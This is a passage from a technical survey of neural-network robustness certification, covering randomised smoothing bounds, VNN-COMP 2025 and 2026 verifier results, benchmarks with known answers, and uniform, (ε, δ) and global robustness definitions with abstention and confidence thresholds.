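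The noise has to suit the norm used to measure the perturbation. On a 784-pixel image, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.16/√784, or about 0.04. Lee and colleagues also analyse noise drawn uniformly between −γ and γ for each coordinate. They give formulas for the ℓ∞ radius and for the radius in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the ℓ1 radius is 0.49 but the ℓ∞ radius is only about 0.0009. They consider the certificates from this noise inadequate and use it mainly to illustrate their method.

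Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so one runs f on many noisy copies of x and uses a lower confidence bound on p. If all of 1,000 copies get the label y, p is at least 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. If all of 100,000 copies do, the radius is 3.81σ. A hundred times the computation increases the radius by only about 55%, even in this ideal case.

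The certificate thus has a known chance of error. If we certify 10,000 test images separately at 99.9% confidence, up to ten of the certificates may be wrong on average. The guarantee also covers only g, not f, which may still have adversarial examples very close to x. Since g is defined by exact probabilities, a deployed version also has to estimate its answer by sampling. It can get the answer wrong, or abstain when the probabilities of the top two classes are too close.

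### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Many of the properties are robustness at one input, but others concern aircraft controllers, power grids and database systems. The 2025 main track had eight teams and 16 sets of instances (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 main track had 13 tools and 24 sets totalling 3,373 instances.

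The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU). It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-place tool, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

The table gives the winner's results on six of the sets. The VGG-16 limit is an average over its instances.

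| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 61.5% |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 80% |
| Residual network (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 88.5% |
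| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 100% |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to certify. The VGG-16 set includes perturbations of a single pixel, which leave most of a huge network's calculations nearly fixed. The vision transformers are tiny but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

The designers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer sets removed images that simple linear bounds could already certify, so these percentages also don't measure the share of ordinary images that a verifier can settle. Konstantin Kaulen got a better estimate by running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. The share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across networks and was highest for a wide CIFAR-10 network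 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. On a 60-instance competition set deliberately chosen to over-represent the slow cases, the winner solved 63%.

Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, which only runs an attack and then tries linear bounds without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as the winner. Branching may not explain the whole gap, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU. Still, finding adversarial examples seems to be much easier than proving that none exist.

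Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for the winning tool. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug.

Rounding causes some disagreements. Many verification algorithms reason about a network that computes with real numbers, while computers run the network with rounded numbers, so the label of an input very close to the decision boundary can depend on the software. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof of robustness and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. Since 2026, the perturbed input has had to obey the limits exactly.

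A larger weakness of the scoring is that the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they treat a proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, a tool that solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 set, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, compared with 123 for the winner. All 200 proofs may be correct, but the designers had removed the images on which an attack succeeded, so a program that always answered "robust" could have got the same score.

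### Testing verifiers on networks with known answers

In May 2026, Troxell and colleagues addressed this problem by building networks whose robustness they could prove by hand. They used nine constructions to create 225 instances, and the correct answer for every instance was "robust". They then ran five verifiers on the instances, with a limit of 600 seconds each on a 32-core server.

| Verifier | Certified | Wrongly reported as not robust | Timed out or unknown | Error or unsupported |
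|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Even the best tool failed on 14% of the instances. The totals depend partly on which kinds of network a tool can process. Marabou, for example, couldn't process any of the 57 networks with attention layers or polynomial activations, but it certified 122 of the other 168.

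Fifty of the instances were contractive convolutional networks. Each layer multiplies the ℓ∞ size of a perturbation by at most a factor λ below 1, so after D layers a perturbation of size ε has size at most λᴰε. With λ = 0.9 and ten layers, a perturbation of size 0.02 shrinks to at most 0.007. The correct class's logit is a constant Γ plus a weighted sum of the changes in the last layer's outputs, and every other logit is zero. The label therefore cannot change if Γ is larger than λᴰε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

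All five verifiers certified all 50 of these networks, with average times from 2 seconds for nnenum to 232 seconds for NeuralSAT. This is expected because the intervals in interval arithmetic shrink by the same factor λ at every such layer. For the basic version of the construction, interval arithmetic alone is enough for a proof. Contraction makes certification easy, though these networks perform no real task.

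The verifiers did much worse on networks with a simple but hidden relationship between ReLUs. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs with inputs γ + t and γ − t, where γ is positive and t depends on the image. The inputs sum to 2γ, so at least one ReLU in each pair is always on, which guarantees robustness. But either ReLU can be off on its own, so a verifier that treats them separately has to consider the impossible case where both are off. PyRAT certified all 14 of these networks and α,β-CROWN certified 13, but NeuralSAT certified only six, Marabou two and nnenum none.

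Another construction gives two ReLUs the same input plus different constants and subtracts the ReLU with the smaller constant from the other. The difference is never negative, so a person can prove robustness in one line. No verifier certified more than 36 of the 46 networks.

Two of the constructions have less certain answers. For the 22 polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues checked the labels with a numerical search from 50 starting points, which could miss an adversarial example. For another 31, they used the mixed-integer program described above to compute each network's exact radius, then set ε slightly below it, in some cases at 99.99% of the radius. Small numerical errors can change the answer when ε is this close to the radius, and Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong "not robust" answers to such errors. A wrong answer of this kind denies a user a valid certificate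 but doesn't give false assurance.

They found a more dangerous error when they set ε slightly above the exact radius, where the correct answer is "not robust". One verifier, which they don't name, sometimes returned "robust". A verifier has to rule out every rival class to certify a label, but one of this program's routines appeared to return only the result for the last rival it checked. The program could therefore certify a network that wasn't robust if an adversarial example existed for an earlier rival but not for the last one. The developers have since fixed the bug.

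A sound algorithm can therefore still produce false certificates if its code has a mistake. Ladner and colleagues suggest a long-term goal of requiring verifiers to output a proof with each claim that a property holds. A separate, much simpler program could then check the proof.

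## Uniform robustness: one radius for a whole dataset

Measuring each input's radius separately produces a long list of numbers. Uniform robustness replaces the list with one requirement. A classifier f is uniformly robust over a set S if

there exists ε > 0 such that, for every x in S and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Uniform robustness requires the same ε to work for every point in S, whereas the pointwise definition lets ε depend on x. Uniform robustness therefore implies that every point in S has a positive radius. Whether the converse holds depends on S.

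### Finite datasets

Suppose S is finite and each of its points has a positive radius. Let r be the smallest of these radii, which exists because S is finite and is positive because it is one of the radii. Let ε = r/2. Every point's radius is larger than ε, so no perturbation within ε changes any label. On a finite dataset, "every point has a positive radius" is therefore equivalent to "one positive radius works for every point."

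The points in a finite test set share a common radius whenever each has a positive radius of its own, so we learn almost nothing about a classifier from the existence of a common radius. If five inputs have radii of 3, 8, 15, 30 and 60 brightness levels, any ε below 3 works for all five, but a perturbation of size 10 can still change the classification of the first two. The definition is demanding only when we fix ε beforehand and require every point to be robust at that ε, because the classifier then fails if even one image in 10,000 is vulnerable.

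### Infinite sets and compactness

On an infinite set, the two orders can give different results. For example, the one-number classifier from the section on pointwise robustness has its boundary at 0. If S contains 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, every point 1/n has a positive radius, 1/n, but no ε works for all of S, because for any positive ε, some 1/n is smaller.

A larger test set will also usually have a smaller common radius, even with the same classifier, because the common radius is the smallest of the radii at the individual points. For example, if we draw N numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the smallest is 1/(N + 1) on average.

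The two orders agree again if S is compact and contains no point of the decision boundary. In Euclidean space, a set is compact if it is bounded and closed, which means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. The proof assumes that the logits are continuous:

1. Every x in S has a positive radius. The highest logit at x is strictly above the others, and by continuity it stays highest throughout some ball around x.
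2. The radius ρ(x) is a continuous function of x. Moving x by a distance t lowers the radius by at most t, as the section on pointwise robustness showed. Applying this to the move back shows that the radius can't rise by more than t either.
3. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its minimum at some point of the set. The radius at that point is positive by step 1, so any smaller ε works for the whole set.

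(If the classifier gives every input the same label, the radii are infinite and any ε works.)

Both parts of compactness, being closed and being bounded, matter. The set 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is bounded but not closed, because its limit, 0, is missing. Adding 0 would close the set, but 0 lies on the decision boundary. The points (1, 1), (2, 1/2), (3, 1/3), … form a closed but unbounded set in the plane. If the decision boundary is the horizontal axis, their distances to it also shrink towards zero.

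### Allowing a share of failures

In practice, researchers fix ε and report the share of points that pass. Robust accuracy and certified accuracy, defined earlier, are both shares of this kind. Another version of the same idea uses two numbers. A classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if

Pr[there exists x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y] ≤ δ,

where y is the true label of x. Here δ is a share of the data, not a perturbation. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, state the definition for a data distribution, and *Concave Certificates* applies it to a finite dataset. It is equivalent to a robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 test points, δ = 0.05 allows 500 failures. (Fukuda and colleagues use the same two letters for a condition on pairs of inputs across a whole input space.)

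The number δ doesn't show which points fail. Pal and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that always answers "dog" is (ε, 0.05)-robust for every ε, although it gets every cat wrong.

*Concave Certificates* also gives an exact condition for (ε, δ)-robustness. A classifier meets it if we can choose a group of data points from each class so that the groups together cover at least 1 − δ of the data and every input within ε of a group gets that group's label. This nearly restates the definition, since the natural choice is the set of points that are correctly labelled and robust. The condition does not make robustness easier to check, and finding the groups is NP-hard, according to the paper.

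Its more substantial extension lets the adversary replace the dataset with any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of ε, rather than only move each point by at most ε. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, when it is moved as efficiently as possible. With exponent p = 1, it is the average distance moved, so an adversary can leave some points alone and move others much further than ε. With p = ∞, it is the largest distance moved, which essentially gives the original definition.

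The table gives the largest error rate an adversary can cause on the five inputs above when ε = 10, assuming all five are correctly labelled.

| Limit on the adversary | Largest error rate |
|---|---|
| Every point moves at most 10 (p = ∞) | 40% |
| Root-mean-square movement at most 10 (p = 2) | 64.5% |
| Average movement at most 10 (p = 1) | 76% |

In the last row, the adversary has a total budget of 50. Changing the three most vulnerable labels uses 3 + 8 + 15 = 26. The remaining 24 is enough to move 80% of the fourth point's probability by 30, so the error rate is 3.8/5.

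Computing this worst case for a deep network is usually intractable, so *Concave Certificates* proves bounds on it. For p = 1 and ε = 1 in our example, the lower bound comes from giving each point the same budget and equals (1/3 + 1/8 + 1/15 + 1/30 + 1/60)/5 = 11.5%. The upper bound comes from treating every point as if it were as vulnerable as the one with radius 3 and equals 33.3%. The true value is 25%. A single very vulnerable point can therefore make the upper bound pessimistic for the whole dataset.

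### Reasons to fix one radius

An engineer writing a security requirement doesn't know which inputs the system will receive, but may know what an attacker can do, such as change each pixel by up to 8/255. A single ε expresses this limit directly. The attacker can make equally large changes to inputs near a decision boundary, so a definition that permits a smaller radius there may not describe the threat.

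A fixed radius also makes models comparable, because each takes the same test on the same points. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a faithful comparison needs complete verification. With an incomplete verifier, a low score may reflect the verifier's weakness rather than the network's. Testing at one ε also takes less computation than measuring radii, since it needs one query per input instead of a binary search.

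The approach also applies outside classification. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) fixes ε and checks, for each training point, that no perturbation within ε changes a controller's output by more than a set tolerance.

This case is strongest when the radius is based on a real threat, but often it isn't. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that researchers usually tested at customary values, such as 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, without giving reasons. Of 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one radius.

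### Differently labelled points must be more than 2ε apart

A classifier can be uniformly robust at ε on a set only if any two points it labels differently are more than 2ε apart, as Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. If two points with different labels were at most 2ε apart, their midpoint would be within ε of both, so it would need to have both labels, which is impossible. This argument works in any norm.

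For a finite dataset, the converse also holds. Suppose points with different true labels are always more than 2ε apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest data point. If x′ is within ε of a data point x, it is more than ε from every data point with a different label, so the nearest data point to x′ has the same label as x. So a classifier that is correct and robust at ε on the whole dataset exists exactly when differently labelled points are more than 2ε apart.

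*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports that real image datasets are separated, which suggests that a lack of separation isn't the main obstacle to robustness on them. But separation only shows that some robust classifier exists. Training may not find that classifier, and the classifier may do badly on new images.

Pal and colleagues prove a version that allows failures. If each class has a region containing at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions, then an (ε, δ + γ)-robust classifier exists.

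They also show that robust points can fill only a small fraction of a high-dimensional region. The inputs are scaled to lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, with the data at least ε from its edge. The ball of radius ε around each robust point must lie inside the region that gets that point's label. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which limits how small a set's volume can be after it expands by ε in every direction, the robust points fill at most a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of that region. With n = 784 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.04%. An (ε, δ)-robust classifier can therefore exist only if at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability in such a small volume. Natural images may well satisfy this condition, since almost all random grids of pixels look like noise.

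### When the radius is too large

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, object that a badly chosen radius can make the wrong classifier score best. Their proof uses only two equally likely points with different labels. If the points lie at 0 and 1 on a line and we want robustness at a radius of 1.1, the most accurate classifier labels both correctly but has a robust error of 100%, because each point is within 1.1 of a point with the other label. A constant classifier gets one point right and never changes its answer, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible. The most robust classifier and the most accurate one therefore give different labels on half the probability mass.

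They also state that this can happen when the radius is only slightly too large. In the two-point example, the largest workable radius is just under 0.5. At a radius of 0.6, a constant classifier is among the most robust, but a classifier with its boundary at 0.7 is equally robust because it protects the point at 0, and it also labels both points correctly. Optimising for robustness may lead to either classifier, and it forces a loss of accuracy only when the radius exceeds 1, the distance between the points.

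Their first theorem partly answers the objection. If a share η of the data lies within r of the most accurate classifier's decision boundary, then that classifier's robust error at r is within η of the best possible, and the most robust classifier's ordinary error is also within η of the best possible. If each input has only one possible label, the two classifiers disagree on at most η of the data. A single radius is therefore harmless if little of the data lies that close to the boundary, but choosing such a radius requires knowing where the boundary should be.

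If labels are partly random, the two classifiers can disagree widely even when η is small. Chowdhury and Urner place the data evenly in two rectangles, one on each side of the vertical axis, with heights from −1 to 1. If the label is 1 with probability 0.51 in the upper halves and 0.49 in the lower halves, the most accurate classifier separates upper from lower and has an error of 49%. At r = 0.05, however, 5% of the data is too close to its boundary, which raises its robust error to 51.6%. A classifier that separates left from right has an error of 50% but no data near its boundary, so it is more robust. The two classifiers disagree on half the data, but their accuracy differs by only one percentage point, so wide disagreement is not always a serious loss.

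### When the radius is too small

A smaller radius avoids these conflicts but may require too little robustness. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with four equally likely points in the plane. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) have label 0, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) have label 1. The two on the left are 0.2 apart, so no classifier can be correct and robust at all four points with a radius above 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 achieves this for every radius below 0.1.

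But this boundary passes needlessly close to (1, 0.9), since the nearest point with the other label is 1.1 away. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest of the four points, has a radius of 0.1 at both points on the left and 0.55 at both on the right. Both classifiers get a perfect score on a uniform test at any radius below 0.1, even though the nearest-neighbour classifier has a much larger radius at (1, 0.9).

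Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, make the same argument about clusters of data. A large radius makes the safe regions of two nearby clusters overlap, while a radius small enough to prevent this is needlessly small for a distant cluster. They propose giving each point x its own region, consisting of all inputs closer to x than to any point where the other label is at least as likely.

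Their ideal classifier agrees with the most accurate one wherever there is data, and everywhere else it copies the label of the nearest data. They prove that it keeps the maximum accuracy even if it must be robust throughout these regions. No classifier with the same accuracy can be robust on strictly larger regions around every point.

With enough data, common methods approach this ideal. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which takes a majority vote among the k closest of n training points, approaches it if k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. If k grows only as fast as log n, the classifier can approach the best possible accuracy and still fail to become robust. This is because robustness requires the vote to be right everywhere in a region, not just at most inputs, and small votes will go wrong somewhere by chance. These results hold in the limit of unlimited data, so they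 give no guarantee for a particular network.

Chowdhury and Urner propose a version computable from a dataset. They take the distance from each data point to the nearest point with a different label, and require the classifier to predict the correct label within a fraction c of that distance. If c is at most 1/2, the balls around points with different labels never overlap. They also suggest adding random points from these balls to the training data, and prove that nearest-neighbour classification still approaches perfect accuracy if labels are deterministic. They developed the argument further in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

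Researchers still vary the radius in training. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) gives each class its own perturbation radius. It proves that if a class's radius stays within a certain range, training shifts weight from non-robust features to robust ones without increasing that class's robust error.

Adaptive radii are a sensible goal for training, but a classifier that meets them may still fail a security requirement. In the four-point example, a classifier can pass the adaptive test even though an attacker with a reach of 0.15 can change the labels of both points on the left. The test allows this because no correct classifier could protect both. Someone deciding whether to deploy the system still needs to know that those inputs are exposed.

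### Robustness curves

Testing at many radii makes the results depend less on an arbitrary choice of radius. A robustness curve plots the robust error against ε. The two classifiers have the following robust errors on the four points.

| Radius | Horizontal boundary | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| Between 0.55 and 1 | 75% | 100% |
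| Above 1 | 100% | 100% |

The ranking reverses at 0.55, because the point (1, 2) has a radius of 1 under the horizontal boundary. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite, non-overlapping lists of radii, there exist a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every radius on the first list and the other is better at every radius on the second.

They also found reversals in trained networks. The table gives robust errors on CIFAR-10 for four training methods, with ε in the ℓ∞ norm.

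| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Training on a provable bound | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 and the highest at 8/255, though only by one percentage point. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers, and the errors were measured with attacks, so the true errors may be higher. Still, a researcher who tested only at 1/255 would have recommended a method that does much worse than the alternative at 8/255.

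The curves can also reveal when a classifier has been trained for the particular radius used in the test. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, Risse and colleagues found a bend in the curve near the training radius. They suggest that training may have moved the boundaries just beyond that radius, which gives a good score there but little protection at larger radii.

Rankings of training methods can also change when researchers retrain the models for each radius. *SORA* (2026) compares four fast methods on CIFAR-10. Against a standard ten-step attack, MultiGrad came second at 4/255 with 66.5% accuracy, 0.4 points behind the best, but fell to 0% at 16/255. These results don't form a robustness curve, because each radius has its own trained model.

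Each point on a curve is a uniform test at a particular ε, so curves do not replace uniform robustness. A curve contains the same information as the distribution of pointwise radii, if we give misclassified points a radius of zero. When two curves cross, we still have to decide which radii matter, and this depends on the attacker and the data. Risse and colleagues accept this and recommend choosing radii based on how far apart the classes are.

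### One perturbation for many inputs

Uniform robustness uses one radius for every input, but the adversary may choose a different perturbation for each. A universal perturbation is a single change u that the adversary adds to every input. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) argues that universal perturbations are often the more realistic threat, because an attacker may not have time to compute a new perturbation for each input as it arrives.

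The two measures again differ in the order of operations. With separate perturbations, we find the worst case for each input and then average over the inputs, whereas with a universal perturbation, we average over the inputs for each u and then find the worst u. The universal value can never be larger, because no single u can do more damage to an input than that input's own worst perturbation.

Suppose a classifier reports the sign of a number, the data are −1 and 1, and ε = 1.5. An adversary can change both labels by adding 1.5 to −1 and subtracting 1.5 from 1, so robust accuracy is 0%. A universal perturbation shifts both points by the same amount and can change at most one label, so accuracy under the worst universal perturbation is 50%. Uniform robustness guarantees resistance to universal perturbations within the same ε, but the converse doesn't hold.

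Xu and Singh use this gap to train less restrictively. For each training input, their method, CITRUS, uses perturbations that fool other inputs in the same batch and leaves out the input's own worst perturbation. This raised ordinary accuracy by up to 10.3% over standard certified training. CITRUS achieved 35.62% certified accuracy against universal perturbations, compared with 1.51% for earlier methods for resisting them, which train on attacks without seeking proofs.

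## Global robustness: a condition on every pair of nearby inputs

Uniform robustness covers only a chosen set of points and the balls around them. Global robustness drops the chosen set. In its literal form, a classifier f is globally robust at ε if

f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

### Only constant classifiers satisfy the literal definition

Suppose f meets this condition for some ε > 0 and the input space is a box. The straight line between any two inputs a and b stays inside the box, so we can move along it from a to b in steps no longer than ε. The label can't change in any step, so a and b have the same label. Since this is true of every pair of inputs, f is constant. A smaller ε only means more steps. For example, an all-black and an all-white MNIST image are 1 apart in ℓ∞, so ten steps connect them at ε = 0.1 and a thousand at ε = 0.001.

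The same holds for any connected input space, meaning one that cannot be split into two non-overlapping, non-empty open sets. Every input shares its label with every input within ε of it, so the inputs with a given label form an open set, and so do all the other inputs. Because the space is connected, one of these two sets must be empty.

The result can fail when the inputs are discrete. If brightness takes only whole values from 0 to 255, a radius below 1 level permits no change, so every classifier satisfies the condition. At a radius of 1 level, the walk is possible again and only constant classifiers pass. Izza and Marques-Silva make the same point about categorical features, with distance measured by the number of features that change.

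A non-constant classifier can also satisfy the condition if the input space consists of pieces more than ε apart. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier fairness verifiers that split the inputs by their categorical features and compare only inputs in the same piece. This approach lets the label depend on the categorical features but not on the continuous ones, so it does not help with images.

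Izza and Marques-Silva draw a stronger conclusion from the fact that every non-constant classifier on real-valued features has a point where no positive radius is safe. They argue that nobody can certify such a classifier as robust, and that results in the VNN-COMP competition indicating robust networks are "necessarily incorrect". Their example is a linear classifier with one input and a boundary at about 0.6946. The training point 0.7 is safe up to a radius of about 0.0054, while the boundary point is not safe at any positive radius. The example shows that the classifier isn't robust everywhere, but the certificate at 0.7 is still true, and each VNN-COMP robustness instance concerns one stated input. It would be wrong to call a whole network robust because a sample of inputs passed.

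They also searched five networks for pairs of nearby inputs with different labels. For three of the networks, they found a pair in all nine tests, at ℓ∞ radii from 0.1 down to 0.001, in at most 51 seconds. The searches on the other two networks, both convolutional, timed out after an hour. Such pairs must exist in those networks too, so the timeouts are not evidence of robustness.

### Letting the model abstain

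Leino and colleagues keep the condition on all pairs but give the model an extra output, ⊥, for abstention. A model is then ε-globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes, where ⊥ does not count as a class. A path of inputs can therefore lead from one class to another, provided it crosses a band of inputs on which the model abstains.

Their construction starts with an ordinary network and a bound K_i on how fast each logit y_i can change per unit of change in the input. Let j be the class with the highest logit at x. The abstention logit is

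y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε over all rivals i ≠ j.

The model names class j if y_j is greater than y_⊥, and abstains otherwise. Within ε of x, the logit of j can fall by at most K_jε and a rival's can rise by at most K_iε. So if y_j exceeds y_⊥, no rival can catch up anywhere in the ball, and the original network is robust at x with radius ε. (The margin-over-Lipschitz certificate uses the same reasoning with a single constant.)

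Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 2, with K values of 1, 1 and 5. At ε = 0.4, the second and third classes contribute 3 + 0.8 = 3.8 and 2 + 2.4 = 4.4, so y_⊥ is 4.4 and the model predicts the first class. At ε = 0.6, they contribute 4.2 and 5.6, so the model abstains. The third class causes the abstention, despite having the lowest logit, because its logit can change fastest.

To make a model globally robust at ε, we build it with radius ε/2. The original network is then robust with radius ε/2 at every input to which the model gives a named class. By the midpoint argument from the section on uniform robustness, the original network can give two such inputs different classes only if they are more than ε apart.

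The width of the abstention band depends on how tight the bounds are. Take a classifier of one number x with logits x and −x. The exact bound is K = 1 for each logit. With these bounds, the model built with ε/2 abstains between −ε/2 and ε/2, a band of width ε, which is the narrowest the definition permits. If we can only prove K ≤ 10, the band is ten times as wide. The guarantee still holds, but the model abstains on many inputs where it doesn't need to.

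Adding K_i and K_j can overestimate how fast the difference between two logits changes, since it assumes that one logit falls as fast as possible while the other rises as fast as possible. For example, logits of 11x and 9x always move in the same direction. Their K values sum to 20, but their difference, 2x, changes at a rate of only 2. Leino and colleagues therefore also give a version that bounds this rate directly.

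The construction is useless on a conventionally trained network. For one such CIFAR-10 network, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 12 million, so at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 the model would need a margin in the millions to avoid abstaining. They therefore train with ⊥ as an additional class that is never the correct answer. The usual training loss then penalises the network whenever the correct class's score does not exceed y_⊥, which pushes the K values down. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way had a bound of 15.8.

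In effect, the resulting model returns an answer only when it can certify that answer at radius ε/2. The K values stay fixed after training, so this check takes almost no time. Checking the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for a method that computes a new Lipschitz bound at each input and more than ten hours for randomised smoothing.

### Exempting inputs with low confidence

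Athavale and colleagues took a different approach in 2024, which leaves the network as it is and exempts uncertain predictions. Classifiers commonly turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class i the value e^(y_i) divided by the sum of e^(y_k) over all classes k. The confidence at x, conf(x), is the largest of these values. For a threshold τ, the condition is

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then f(x) = f(x′).

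At a decision boundary the top two classes tie, so neither can have a confidence above 0.5. Boundary points are therefore exempt whenever τ is at least 0.5. The condition requires confidence to be at most τ at every input within ε of an input with a different label.

This is a margin requirement in another form. If the confidence is above τ, the top logit exceeds every other logit by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 2.2 for τ = 0.9 and 4.6 for τ = 0.99. Raising τ weakens the condition because it exempts more inputs.

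In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) call this condition asymmetric, because x must be confident but x′ need not be, and argue that it is often too strict. If a small change turns a 95% confident "dog" into a 60% confident "cat", a system that sends uncertain cases to a person will catch the mistake. Their symmetric condition requires the labels to agree only if both confidences are above τ.

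They illustrate the difference with a classifier of one number x whose logits are x and 0. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 only when x is above about 1.1 or below about −1.1. These two confident regions are about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric condition holds at ε = 1.5. The asymmetric condition fails at that radius because an input just above 1.1 is confidently in one class, while −0.4 is in the other with a confidence of about 0.6.

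The symmetric condition is the abstention definition applied to a model that outputs ⊥ whenever its confidence is τ or less. The midpoint argument also applies. If the asymmetric condition holds at ε/2, any two confident inputs at most ε apart both have the same label as their midpoint, so the symmetric condition holds at ε. In the example, the largest radius is 1.1 for the asymmetric condition and 2.2 for the symmetric one.

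### Checking two runs at once

A pointwise verifier fixes x and searches only for x′, whereas a verifier for a global condition must search for both inputs. A violation of the global condition is a pair of runs of the network, neither of which is wrong by itself. Computer scientists call such a condition a 2-safety property, a kind of hyperproperty (a property that relates several runs of a program).

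Self-composition turns global robustness into an ordinary verification problem. Athavale and colleagues make a second copy of the network with the same weights but its own variables, and treat the two copies as one network with two inputs. They constrain each feature to differ between x and x′ by at most its permitted amount. Then, for each class i, they use a solver to search for a pair where the first copy predicts i with confidence above τ and the second copy predicts something else. If no such pair exists for any class, the condition holds.

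The doubled network is much harder to verify than a single copy in a small ball. With n unstable ReLUs per copy, there are up to 2²ⁿ on-off patterns instead of 2ⁿ. More ReLUs are also unstable, because each input feature now varies over its full range.

Softmax is also difficult to handle, because solvers such as Marabou accept only piecewise-linear functions. The confidence of class i equals the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), at t = y_i − log(the sum of e^(y_k) over the rival classes). With n classes, that logarithm lies between the highest rival logit and the same logit plus log(n − 1). Replacing the logarithm with the lower end of this range gives an upper bound on the confidence, and using the upper end gives a lower bound. A function made of 35 straight segments approximates the sigmoid.

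With two classes there is only one rival, so this replacement is exact. With more classes, the gap between the bounds can reach (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. Certifying a threshold τ requires proving the condition at τ minus this maximum gap, and the method's soundness proof also requires an approximate confidence above 0.5. These requirements rule out even a classifier for the ten digits, and Athavale and colleagues limit the method to between two and five outputs.

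### Results on small networks

The 2024 experiments used four networks with at most 50 neurons each, trained on tables of credit applicants, incomes, law students and criminal defendants. For the credit network, the solver found violating pairs at thresholds below 0.7 and proved that the condition holds above 0.75 at every radius tested, from 0.001 to 1. It proved the condition for the other three networks at thresholds above 0.5, and each proof took 50 seconds or less.

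A guarantee that holds at every radius is suspect. If ε is large enough to cover the whole input space, one input above the confidence threshold forces all the others to share its label. A non-constant classifier can then pass only if no input reaches the threshold, so the guarantee covers no inputs. If categorical features have to stay fixed, the same reasoning applies within each combination of their values. Athavale and colleagues state that the credit network is robust at all distances for inputs with confidence above 0.75. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that they didn't check whether any input reaches that confidence.

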